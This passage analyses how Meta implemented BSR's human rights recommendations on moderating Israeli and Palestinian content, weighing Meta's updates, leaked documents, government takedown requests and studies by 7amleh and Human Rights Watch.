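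Meta takes urgent reports from Trusted Partners, civil society organisations that have a special channel for reporting content and moderation errors. BSR had asked for more staff and resources so that Meta could respond promptly. Meta clarified what the channel was for, improved the reporting tools and said it was responding faster, but gave no response times. According to Meta's *Human rights report*, published in August 2026, reports from Trusted Partners led the company to remove more than 60,000 pieces of content worldwide in 2025. That figure does not show how well the channel works for people trying to restore a post.

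Meta developed a way for international courts and accountability bodies to ask it to keep data longer if the data is relevant to their investigations. BSR's recommendation on evidence was broader, concerning posts that might help a person in a future claim, when there may be no investigation yet and nobody able to make the request.

### The five unfinished recommendations

Meta gave different reasons for the four recommendations it will not pursue.

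**Specific reasons for strikes (5).** Meta said it already gave users specific reasons in the "vast majority of cases", and that in 2022 it had made its messages more specific for 43 kinds of violation. The messages still didn't cover some violations of the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) policy. Meta aimed to add these in the first half of 2024, then spent the rest of that year assessing whether it could. In December 2025 it put the work aside because other projects had higher priority. Users may therefore still not learn exactly how a post broke the DOI policy, which affected Palestinians more than any other.

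**Guidance for moderators (7).** Meta decided not to publish its internal resources. It offered to explain its DOI rules better in public instead.

**Hate speech by target (16).** In 2022 Meta cited the difficulty of measuring hate speech in this much detail and a risk of profiling. By 2024 it had tested a method for finding differences in how its products worked for people of different races and ethnicities. In the final update it dropped the recommendation, citing limited resources and the need to deal with wider policy changes first. This leaves unresolved the problem BSR found in 2021, when Meta could not tell whether antisemitic content had increased.

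**Research on counterterrorism law (20).** BSR asked for public research, which would have informed governments as well as companies. Meta replied that it does not "direct or fund legal guidance for other companies" and encouraged experts to approach the authorities that administer sanctions.

The recommendation on government requests (14) has a more complicated history. Governments sometimes ask Meta to remove posts that are legal but may break its own rules. If Meta agrees, the removal looks like ordinary moderation and does not appear in its figures on content restricted under local law. In 2021 Meta had promised the Oversight Board five figures for each country:

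- the number of requests;
- the number of posts they covered;
- how many of those posts it removed under its own rules;
- how many it restricted under local law;
- how many it left alone.

Meta later blamed the delay on confidentiality obligations, requests that arrive in many formats, and internal systems that do not record them consistently. In December 2025 it said it was still committed to the recommendation and would try to give a timeline in its regular reports on the Oversight Board.

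In its next such report, published in March 2026, Meta closed the Board's parallel recommendation from the Al Jazeera case as complete, although implemented only in part, and said there would be no further updates. It pointed to its reports on requests from EU member states and Turkish authorities, and to individual case studies. None of these includes a count for Israel, and Israel is not among the 17 countries Meta names for its 2025 case studies on political speech. Meta did not say whether its decision also closed BSR's recommendation, but it had promised updates on that recommendation in the same series of reports where it has now stopped reporting on the Board's.

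### The fixes after October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel and killed civilians, and war in Gaza followed. By then Meta had put the blocklist procedure and the Hebrew classifier in place, but not the new Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) rules or the routing of Arabic content to reviewers by dialect.

Meta responded to a surge of hateful comments on Instagram by making its automatic filters stricter. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that the number of comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories rose five- to tenfold, and that Meta lowered the threshold for acting on offensive content from 80% to 40%. Meta was satisfied with the results in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but hateful comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so it tightened the filters again there. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell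 revealed this second change in the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). Employees objected on an internal forum for Muslim staff, where one wrote that "what we’re saying and what we’re doing seem completely opposed".

Suppose a filter gives each of 1,000 comments a 45% chance of breaking the rules, and these probabilities are accurate, so about 450 of the comments break the rules. With a threshold of 80%, the filter leaves all 1,000 visible. Lowering the threshold to 40% hides them all, including the roughly 550 that don't break the rules.

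Meta had a reason to accept more mistakes, since threats and harassment had surged during a war, and a Meta manager identified the Palestinian territories as the main remaining source. But BSR had warned a year earlier that Meta's classifiers were probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, so their scores were likely to be least reliable where Meta relied on them most. If Meta used the same classifier to measure the surge, some of the content it counted may have been harmless.

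The disparity in May 2021 arose because Meta had a classifier in one language and not in the other, whereas this one arose because its managers chose a stricter setting for one territory in October 2023. In December, Human Rights Watch (2023) listed overreliance on automated tools among the causes of what it called systemic censorship of Palestine content. Senator Warren's office also wrote to Meta about press reports that Instagram had labelled the Palestinian flag emoji "potentially offensive".

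There is less evidence on the Hebrew classifier. The Press Council of South Africa's *Unprecedented surge in hate speech against Palestinians on digital platforms* reports secondhand that internal Meta documents from October 2023 showed the classifiers were not effective. Nadim Nashif of 7amleh told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta was "doing something", but that it was "not very effective".

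In August 2024, a former employee leaked internal Meta guidelines to The Guardian, which published *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*. The guidelines indicated that Meta did not measure the accuracy of Hebrew and Arabic moderation in the same way. Extracts republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre specify that Meta had no "policy precision" measure for Hebrew. Meta answered that it had "multiple systems in place" for Hebrew, including evaluation by Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors.

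Both accounts can be true, because Meta could have audited Hebrew decisions without calculating that particular measure. Still, a company that measures two languages differently will struggle to show that it treats them equally. The former employee thought the difference could lead to over-enforcement in Arabic. The documents do not establish that, because the lack of a Hebrew measure does not show how many Arabic posts Meta wrongly removed.

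### The January 2025 changes

In January 2025 Meta changed its moderation worldwide. It loosened its Hateful Conduct policy to allow more discussion of subjects such as immigration and gender. It planned to focus its automated systems on illegal and high-severity violations, including terrorism, and to wait for a user's report before acting on less severe ones. It also began requiring much greater confidence before removing most posts.

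The higher bar should mean fewer wrongful removals, including of Palestinian posts, but the new division of labour could bring back part of the imbalance BSR found. Meta still searches proactively for terrorist content, the area where its rules affect Palestinians most, but it may again act on Hebrew hate speech below the high-severity level only if someone reports it. As an exception, Meta may continue to search for hateful conduct by default in countries in conflict or crisis, and it gives Libya as an example. The Middle East was also under Meta's crisis protocol in 2025, so the exception may have covered Israel and Palestine, but Meta has not confirmed this.

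Meta has since published more about its mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a fall of more than 75% in enforcement errors, but only for the United States. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimated that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted in a quarter. If people posted 200 billion items, that could still mean up to 200 million mistakes. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a more useful figure, a global "enforcement precision" of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. If precision means the share of enforcement decisions that were correct, about one in eleven on Facebook was wrong.

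These are global or American averages, so the error rate in Palestinian Arabic could be much higher. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish accuracy figures for its hate speech enforcement that can be compared across languages. In March 2026 Meta was still working on this.

Critics of the January changes have focused on the United States. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports a study by the campaign group CCDH, which found that threats against American lawmakers had increased. Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". But posts the looser policy permits no longer count as violations, so the rate could stay level while users saw more of those posts. Without the breakdown in recommendation 16, an overall rate also cannot show whether attacks on Palestinians or Jews rose while attacks on other groups fell.

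## How 7amleh responded, and the evidence it offers

On 27 September 2022, five days after BSR's report came out, 7amleh and about 70 other organisations responded in a joint statement. Human Rights Watch signed and posted it. The statement praised BSR's professionalism and its engagement with affected people, and took its findings on Arabic and Hebrew as further evidence of problems that 7amleh had documented for years. The signatories backed BSR's recommendations and asked Meta for a detailed timetable. But they thought BSR was wrong to call the bias unintentional and had underestimated the Israeli government's role.

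### Did the bias become intentional?

The signatories' argument about intent has three steps:

1. For years, civil society groups told Meta that its moderation harmed Palestinians disproportionately.
2. Meta therefore knew of the harm, and did not take appropriate action.
3. So even if the bias began as unintentional, it became intentional.

Access Now, a digital rights group that also signed, argued in its own statement that because Meta knew of its biases, "the negligence cannot be unintentional".

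Good evidence supports the first step. On 7 May 2021, before the fighting began, for example, thirty organisations publicly accused social media companies of silencing Palestinians. The second step is more open to dispute, since BSR wrote that Meta was already making progress on many of its recommendations. The signatories could reply that Meta still entered the crisis with a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

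The conclusion follows only if knowingly leaving a harm in place is the same as intending it. A bus company that keeps running old buses it knows have no wheelchair ramps is responsible for excluding disabled passengers, but it does not run the buses in order to exclude them. BSR's definition of intentional bias requires deliberately different treatment, so the argument does not show intentional bias in May 2021 under that definition.

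It shows the gap in that definition, since a company deserves more blame for a flaw it has known about for years than for one nobody there has noticed. Under the UN Guiding Principles, Meta had to address the harm in either case. Human Rights Watch relied on this in its 2023 report, arguing that Meta had "long been on notice" and had failed in its due diligence.

The charge of intent is stronger for October 2023, when Meta already had BSR's warning about Palestinian Arabic. 7amleh's *Civil Society Statement in Response to Meta’s Letter* (2024), written with other groups, cites the Wall Street Journal's report that Meta's comment filter used a threshold of 25% for Palestine and 40% for the rest of the Middle East. Meta set different thresholds deliberately, but it could have had a good reason, and it pointed to persistent hateful comments. Whether 25% was justified depends on how many harmless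 comments the filter hid, which Meta has not published.

### Israeli takedown requests

The second objection concerned the Cyber Unit in Israel's State Attorney's Office. *Protection Gaps in Public Law Governing Cyberspace* (Shadmy and Shany, 2021) describes how the unit works. Israeli security agencies bring posts to the unit, which considers whether they are illegal and then asks the platform to remove them. The unit does not need a court order, and the platform can refuse.

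Two Israeli organisations challenged this practice, and the High Court rejected their petition in April 2021. The court held that the requests were government acts, because the unit had the power to bring mandatory regulation on platforms that systematically refused them. But it found that the petitioners had not shown that any request infringed a particular right. Shadmy and Shany object that users could hardly provide such evidence, since a platform tells them that a post broke its rules, not that a government reported it.

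The signatories wrote that the unit sent Meta tens of thousands of requests a year and that Meta had historically complied with around 90%. The percentage probably comes from the unit's report for 2019, in which 90% of 19,606 requests were approved, according to *Who gets to define incitement?* (Auslender, 2021), an article in the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Those requests went to all platforms, so the joint statement overstated the number sent to Meta. Adalah, one of the two petitioners, pointed out that a single request can cover tens or even hundreds of posts, so the number of posts may be much higher than the number of requests.

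Other figures go back to 2016, when Israel's justice minister claimed a compliance rate of up to 95%, according to Fortune's *Why Facebook and Google Are Complying With Israel to Delete Certain Content* (2016). The most recent figure comes from leaked Meta data, which Ahmed, Rodelo and colleagues reported for Drop Site News in *Meta whistleblowers reveal alleged Israeli-led censorship global campaign targeting pro-Palestinian speech* (2025).

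| Period | Requests | Share accepted | Platforms covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Not given | Up to 95% | Facebook, Google and YouTube | Fortune |
| 2018 | 14,283 | 92% | All | Adalah; Human Rights Watch |
| 2019 | 19,606 | 90% | All | Auslender |
| First ten days of fighting, May 2021 | 692 | About 57% | Facebook and Instagram | Auslender |
| All of 2021 | 5,990 | 82% | All | Human Rights Watch |
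| 7 October to mid-November 2023 | 9,500 | 94% | All (nearly 60% went to Meta) | Human Rights Watch |
| 7 October 2023 to early 2025 | Not given | 94% | Meta | Ahmed and colleagues |

The acceptance rate was lowest in the weeks BSR examined, when Facebook had accepted 61% of its 502 requests and Instagram 45% of its 190, or 57% combined. This count was interim, and the State Attorney's Office told Calcalist that platforms had not yet answered about 30% of requests and had refused very few.

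7amleh's *Meta must end the systematic censorship of Palestinian content globally* adds, citing the leaked data, that Meta removed more than 90,000 posts at Israel's request after 7 October 2023. It also counts tens of millions of posts that automated systems removed or suppressed. Those are harder to attribute to Israel, since such systems also act on posts that no government has reported.

In 2026 Israel used the same channel during its war with Iran. The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* describes internal records that include requests to remove posts mourning Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, or showing the impact of Iranian missiles. In some cases Israel claimed only that a post broke Meta's rules, not that it was illegal. Meta granted some requests but, according to one source, had so far declined to ban all images of war damage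 in Israel. The requests reused wording about the October 2023 attack from earlier requests about Gaza. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford legal scholar, told The Intercept that the reuse suggested Israeli officials did not expect a careful review.

Meta (2025) rejected the Drop Site allegations. It said it does not remove content "simply because someone tells us to", and that it first checks whether a post breaks its policies and, if not, carries out a legal review and then human rights due diligence. It added that no other company had carried out and disclosed third-party human rights due diligence on Israel and Palestine. A spokesperson told The Intercept in 2026 that Meta applies the same policies to a post regardless of who reports it.

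A 94% acceptance rate is compatible with Meta's account. If the Cyber Unit chooses posts that plainly break the rules, nearly all of its requests will be approved whether Meta's review is careful or cursory. To determine which it was, independent reviewers would have to judge a random sample of the posts Meta removed, without knowing who had reported them.

Even if Meta judged every post correctly, the outcome would not be even-handed. Its rules restrict praise of Hamas and of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but not of the Israeli army. When a state pays staff to search for violations of those rules, Meta will remove more posts from the people whose content they search.

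The objection to BSR is therefore partly right. Access Now went too far in writing that BSR ignored the requests, because BSR named the State Attorney's Office when it recommended that Meta publish the number of government reports. But BSR suggested only two possible root causes of over-enforcement for Meta to investigate, inaccurate Arabic classifiers and poor routing, and neither involves governments. Meta has still not published the number of government reports, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the requests contributed.

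### What 7amleh made of Meta's follow-up

In September 2023, 7amleh (2023) welcomed Meta's first progress update. It called the overhaul of the DOI policy a step in the right direction, and praised the Hebrew classifier while asking for data on how well it detected hate speech. It also welcomed "the addition of a dialect-specific Arabic classifier", but this overstated Meta's progress, since Meta had only planned to identify dialects.

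7amleh's main complaint was that Meta had closed several recommendations too early. It objected in particular to Meta's refusal to publish key parts of its guidance to moderators. The complaint also applies to the review of the ban on praise, which Meta closed before it had a new policy. But Meta had left ten recommendations open, and it later published two more updates.

7amleh's tone was sharper by October 2024. In a joint letter published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), 7amleh and 11 other organisations acknowledged "important changes and improvements" but called Meta's investment insufficient. They said Meta was still over-moderating Palestinian content while inflammatory Hebrew speech was "running rampant". Among other things, they asked Meta for accuracy, precision and recall figures for its Hebrew classifier.

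These are standard measures. As an invented example, suppose that 200 of 10,000 Hebrew posts break the rules and the classifier flags 100 posts, 80 of them correctly.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged posts that break the rules: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **Recall** is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags: 80 of 200, or 40%.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all posts that it classifies correctly: 9,860 of 10,000, or 98.6%.

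Accuracy is the least useful measure here. Most posts are harmless, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Low precision leads to over-enforcement, and low recall leads to under-enforcement, which was BSR's main concern about Hebrew. Meta could report high precision for Hebrew even if its classifier missed most hostile posts.

Recall is also harder to measure, because Meta's reviewers would have to label a random sample of posts, including ones the classifier had not flagged. In this example, they would read 50 posts for every violation they found. Meta has estimated how common violations are in whole markets, so it has done similar work. Its final update, in December 2025, gave none of the three figures.

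7amleh does not appear to have published a direct reply to that update. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group that signed the 2024 letter, criticised the separate annual human rights report Meta released the same month, calling it superficial and in many ways outdated.

### The 2026 study

7amleh published its largest body of evidence in June 2026. *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026) analyses 3,520 cases that users submitted to 7or, 7amleh's Palestinian Observatory of Digital Rights Violations. The cases are split almost equally between Facebook and Instagram. Fabio Cristiano, a conflict researcher at Utrecht University, led the work. 7amleh supplied the data and helped revise the draft.

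Some individual cases are hard to defend. Instagram cited the DOI policy when it removed pictures of women holding a Palestinian flag at their graduation. A journalist lost access to live video for 90 days over a post that cited the Israeli newspaper Haaretz in reporting that the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar had thrown grenades at soldiers. Meta's rules allow news reporting about designated people.

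The researchers could identify the policy behind 1,144 cases (32.5%), and in 654 of those (57.2%) it was the DOI policy. Among journalists the share was 71.1%. This fits BSR's finding that the policy affected Palestinians more, and shows that complaints about it continued after 2021. The policy's share of the identifiable cases fell from 62.7% before 7 October 2023 to 48.4% afterwards.

The 32.5% includes cases in which the researchers inferred the policy themselves, so Meta may have named a policy less often than that. But 1,091 cases came without a screenshot of Meta's action, and some of those users may have received a reason they did not pass on. Kishtwari (2026), in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds*, reported for Novara Media that Meta gave a reason in only a third of cases, which the figure does not show. The study also cannot settle whether Meta gives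 specific reasons in the "vast majority of cases", as the company maintains.

#### What self-selected cases can show

Everyone in the dataset believed that Meta had treated them wrongly and knew where to report it. Their cases can establish that a kind of mistake keeps happening to similar people, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody outside Meta knows how many decisions they came from. The 654 DOI cases could be part of ten thousand DOI decisions about Palestinian content or of ten million. There is also no matching set of Hebrew cases. Cristiano accepts both points, writing that the study does not measure whether Meta is more likely to wrongly moderate Palestinian content than other content.

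Selection affects the smaller findings too. Account suspensions were the most common penalty, at 33.7% of cases, compared with 25% for removed posts. Cristiano concludes that Meta relied mainly on penalties against whole accounts. But people who lose an account have more reason to complain than people who lose one post, so the same pattern could appear even if Meta removed far more posts than it suspended accounts.

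#### Appeals and restorations

7amleh is one of Meta's Trusted Partners, and appealed 2,828 of the cases through that channel. Meta sent no reply to 1,355 of them, nearly half. It reversed its decision in 926 cases, about a third of those appealed. These reversals are strong evidence of wrongful enforcement, since Meta undid the penalty, though some concerned security problems such as hacked accounts. Meta gave no clear reason for about two-thirds of the reversals.

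The study's summary also reports that restorations rose from 17 before 7 October 2023 to 330 afterwards. These add up to 347, far short of the total of 926, because they count only appeals that Meta answered, as the tables in the body show. Meta must therefore have restored roughly 580 posts or accounts without answering the appeals. It left only 342 appeals unanswered after 7 October, so even if it had granted all of those, more than 200 of these restorations would date from before. The earlier total was therefore far higher than 17, and the published figures do not show how much total restorations rose.

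Cristiano also reports that Meta admitted many more mistakes after 7 October. Meta described content as "incorrectly removed" in 14 appeals before that date (0.8%) and 248 afterwards (23%). The study concludes that moderation became less accurate, but the figures could also have risen because Meta reviewed appeals more carefully or began to admit errors it used to correct without saying so. Meta did become more responsive, replying to 41% of appeals before 7 October and 68% after. 7amleh may also have become better at choosing which cases to appeal.

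The researchers' own judgements are a better guide than the admissions. Among appeals that Meta answered, they rated 20.6% of decisions as unfair before 7 October and 51.5% after. Much of that increase occurred because they had enough information to judge more of the later cases. Among the cases they could judge, the unfair share rose from 78% to 90%. Moderation may well have become less accurate, since Meta had lowered its thresholds, but the change in these cases is much smaller than the jump in admissions suggests.

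The study splits its cases at 7 October 2023, so it mostly does not test Meta's later fixes, such as routing Arabic posts by dialect, which began in November 2024. The exception is the July 2024 relaxation of Meta's rule on the word "shaheed". Complaints about the word fell after that change, although it was involved in only 17 cases in five years.

Cristiano makes the strongest claim in the title, where "platformicide" means the "structural and intentional erasure" of Palestinians from social media. In 7amleh's *New Research Reveals Systematic Suppression of Palestinian Digital Content Across Meta Platforms* (2026), Nadim Nashif, 7amleh's director, attributes the results to "structural bias and racism". The cases support the claim of a recurring pattern, but they do not establish intent because they contain little evidence of why Meta's managers acted as they did. Kishtwari asked Meta for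 comment on the study but printed no reply.

### Human Rights Watch's cases

Human Rights Watch collected a second set of cases in October and November 2023, also from Facebook and Instagram. It publicly asked, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for reports of censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. Researchers reviewed 1,285 reports and excluded those that lacked evidence, were off topic or might have incited violence. Of the 1,050 that remained, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel.

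That ratio is weak evidence of how Meta treated the two sides, because it also depends on who followed Human Rights Watch and chose to write in. The organisation warned that its cases did not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship.

Unlike the posts in 7amleh's data, most of these were in English, and they came from more than 60 countries, so poor handling of Palestinian Arabic cannot explain most of these removals. Meta cited its spam rule most often, rather than DOI, and applied it to comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now". It cited its nudity rule when it removed several users' posts of an image of a dead man holding his dead daughter, although both were clothed. In more than 300 cases, users could not appeal because the appeal function did not work.

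Meta told Human Rights Watch that its temporary crisis measures could have unintended effects, "like inadvertently limiting harmless or even helpful content". It also said it could not always review everything during a conflict, and that users outside the European Union could not appeal when Meta reduced a post's reach.

### Counting hostile posts in Hebrew

There is less evidence for the other half of 7amleh's case, that Meta leaves up too much Hebrew incitement. The 2022 joint statement cites 7amleh's index of racism and hate speech, which recorded 15 times as much violent speech between 6 and 21 May 2021 as in the same period a year earlier. The signatories used the figure to argue that Meta should build a lexicon of Hebrew hate speech.

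The statement does not name the platforms behind the index, so readers cannot attribute the increase to Facebook or Instagram. It does not give the total number of posts either. People post far more during a war, so the amount of violent speech could rise steeply even if its share of all posts rose much less. The increase also does not show how many violent posts Meta failed to remove.

Users sent Human Rights Watch examples of content that Meta had left up, though the organization did not study such content. One user had reported a comment hoping that Israel would "wipe Palestine off the face of the earth", and Instagram replied that it broke no rules. Such examples show that Meta missed or tolerated some hostile posts, but calculating the share that its Hebrew classifier misses would require the classifier's recall.
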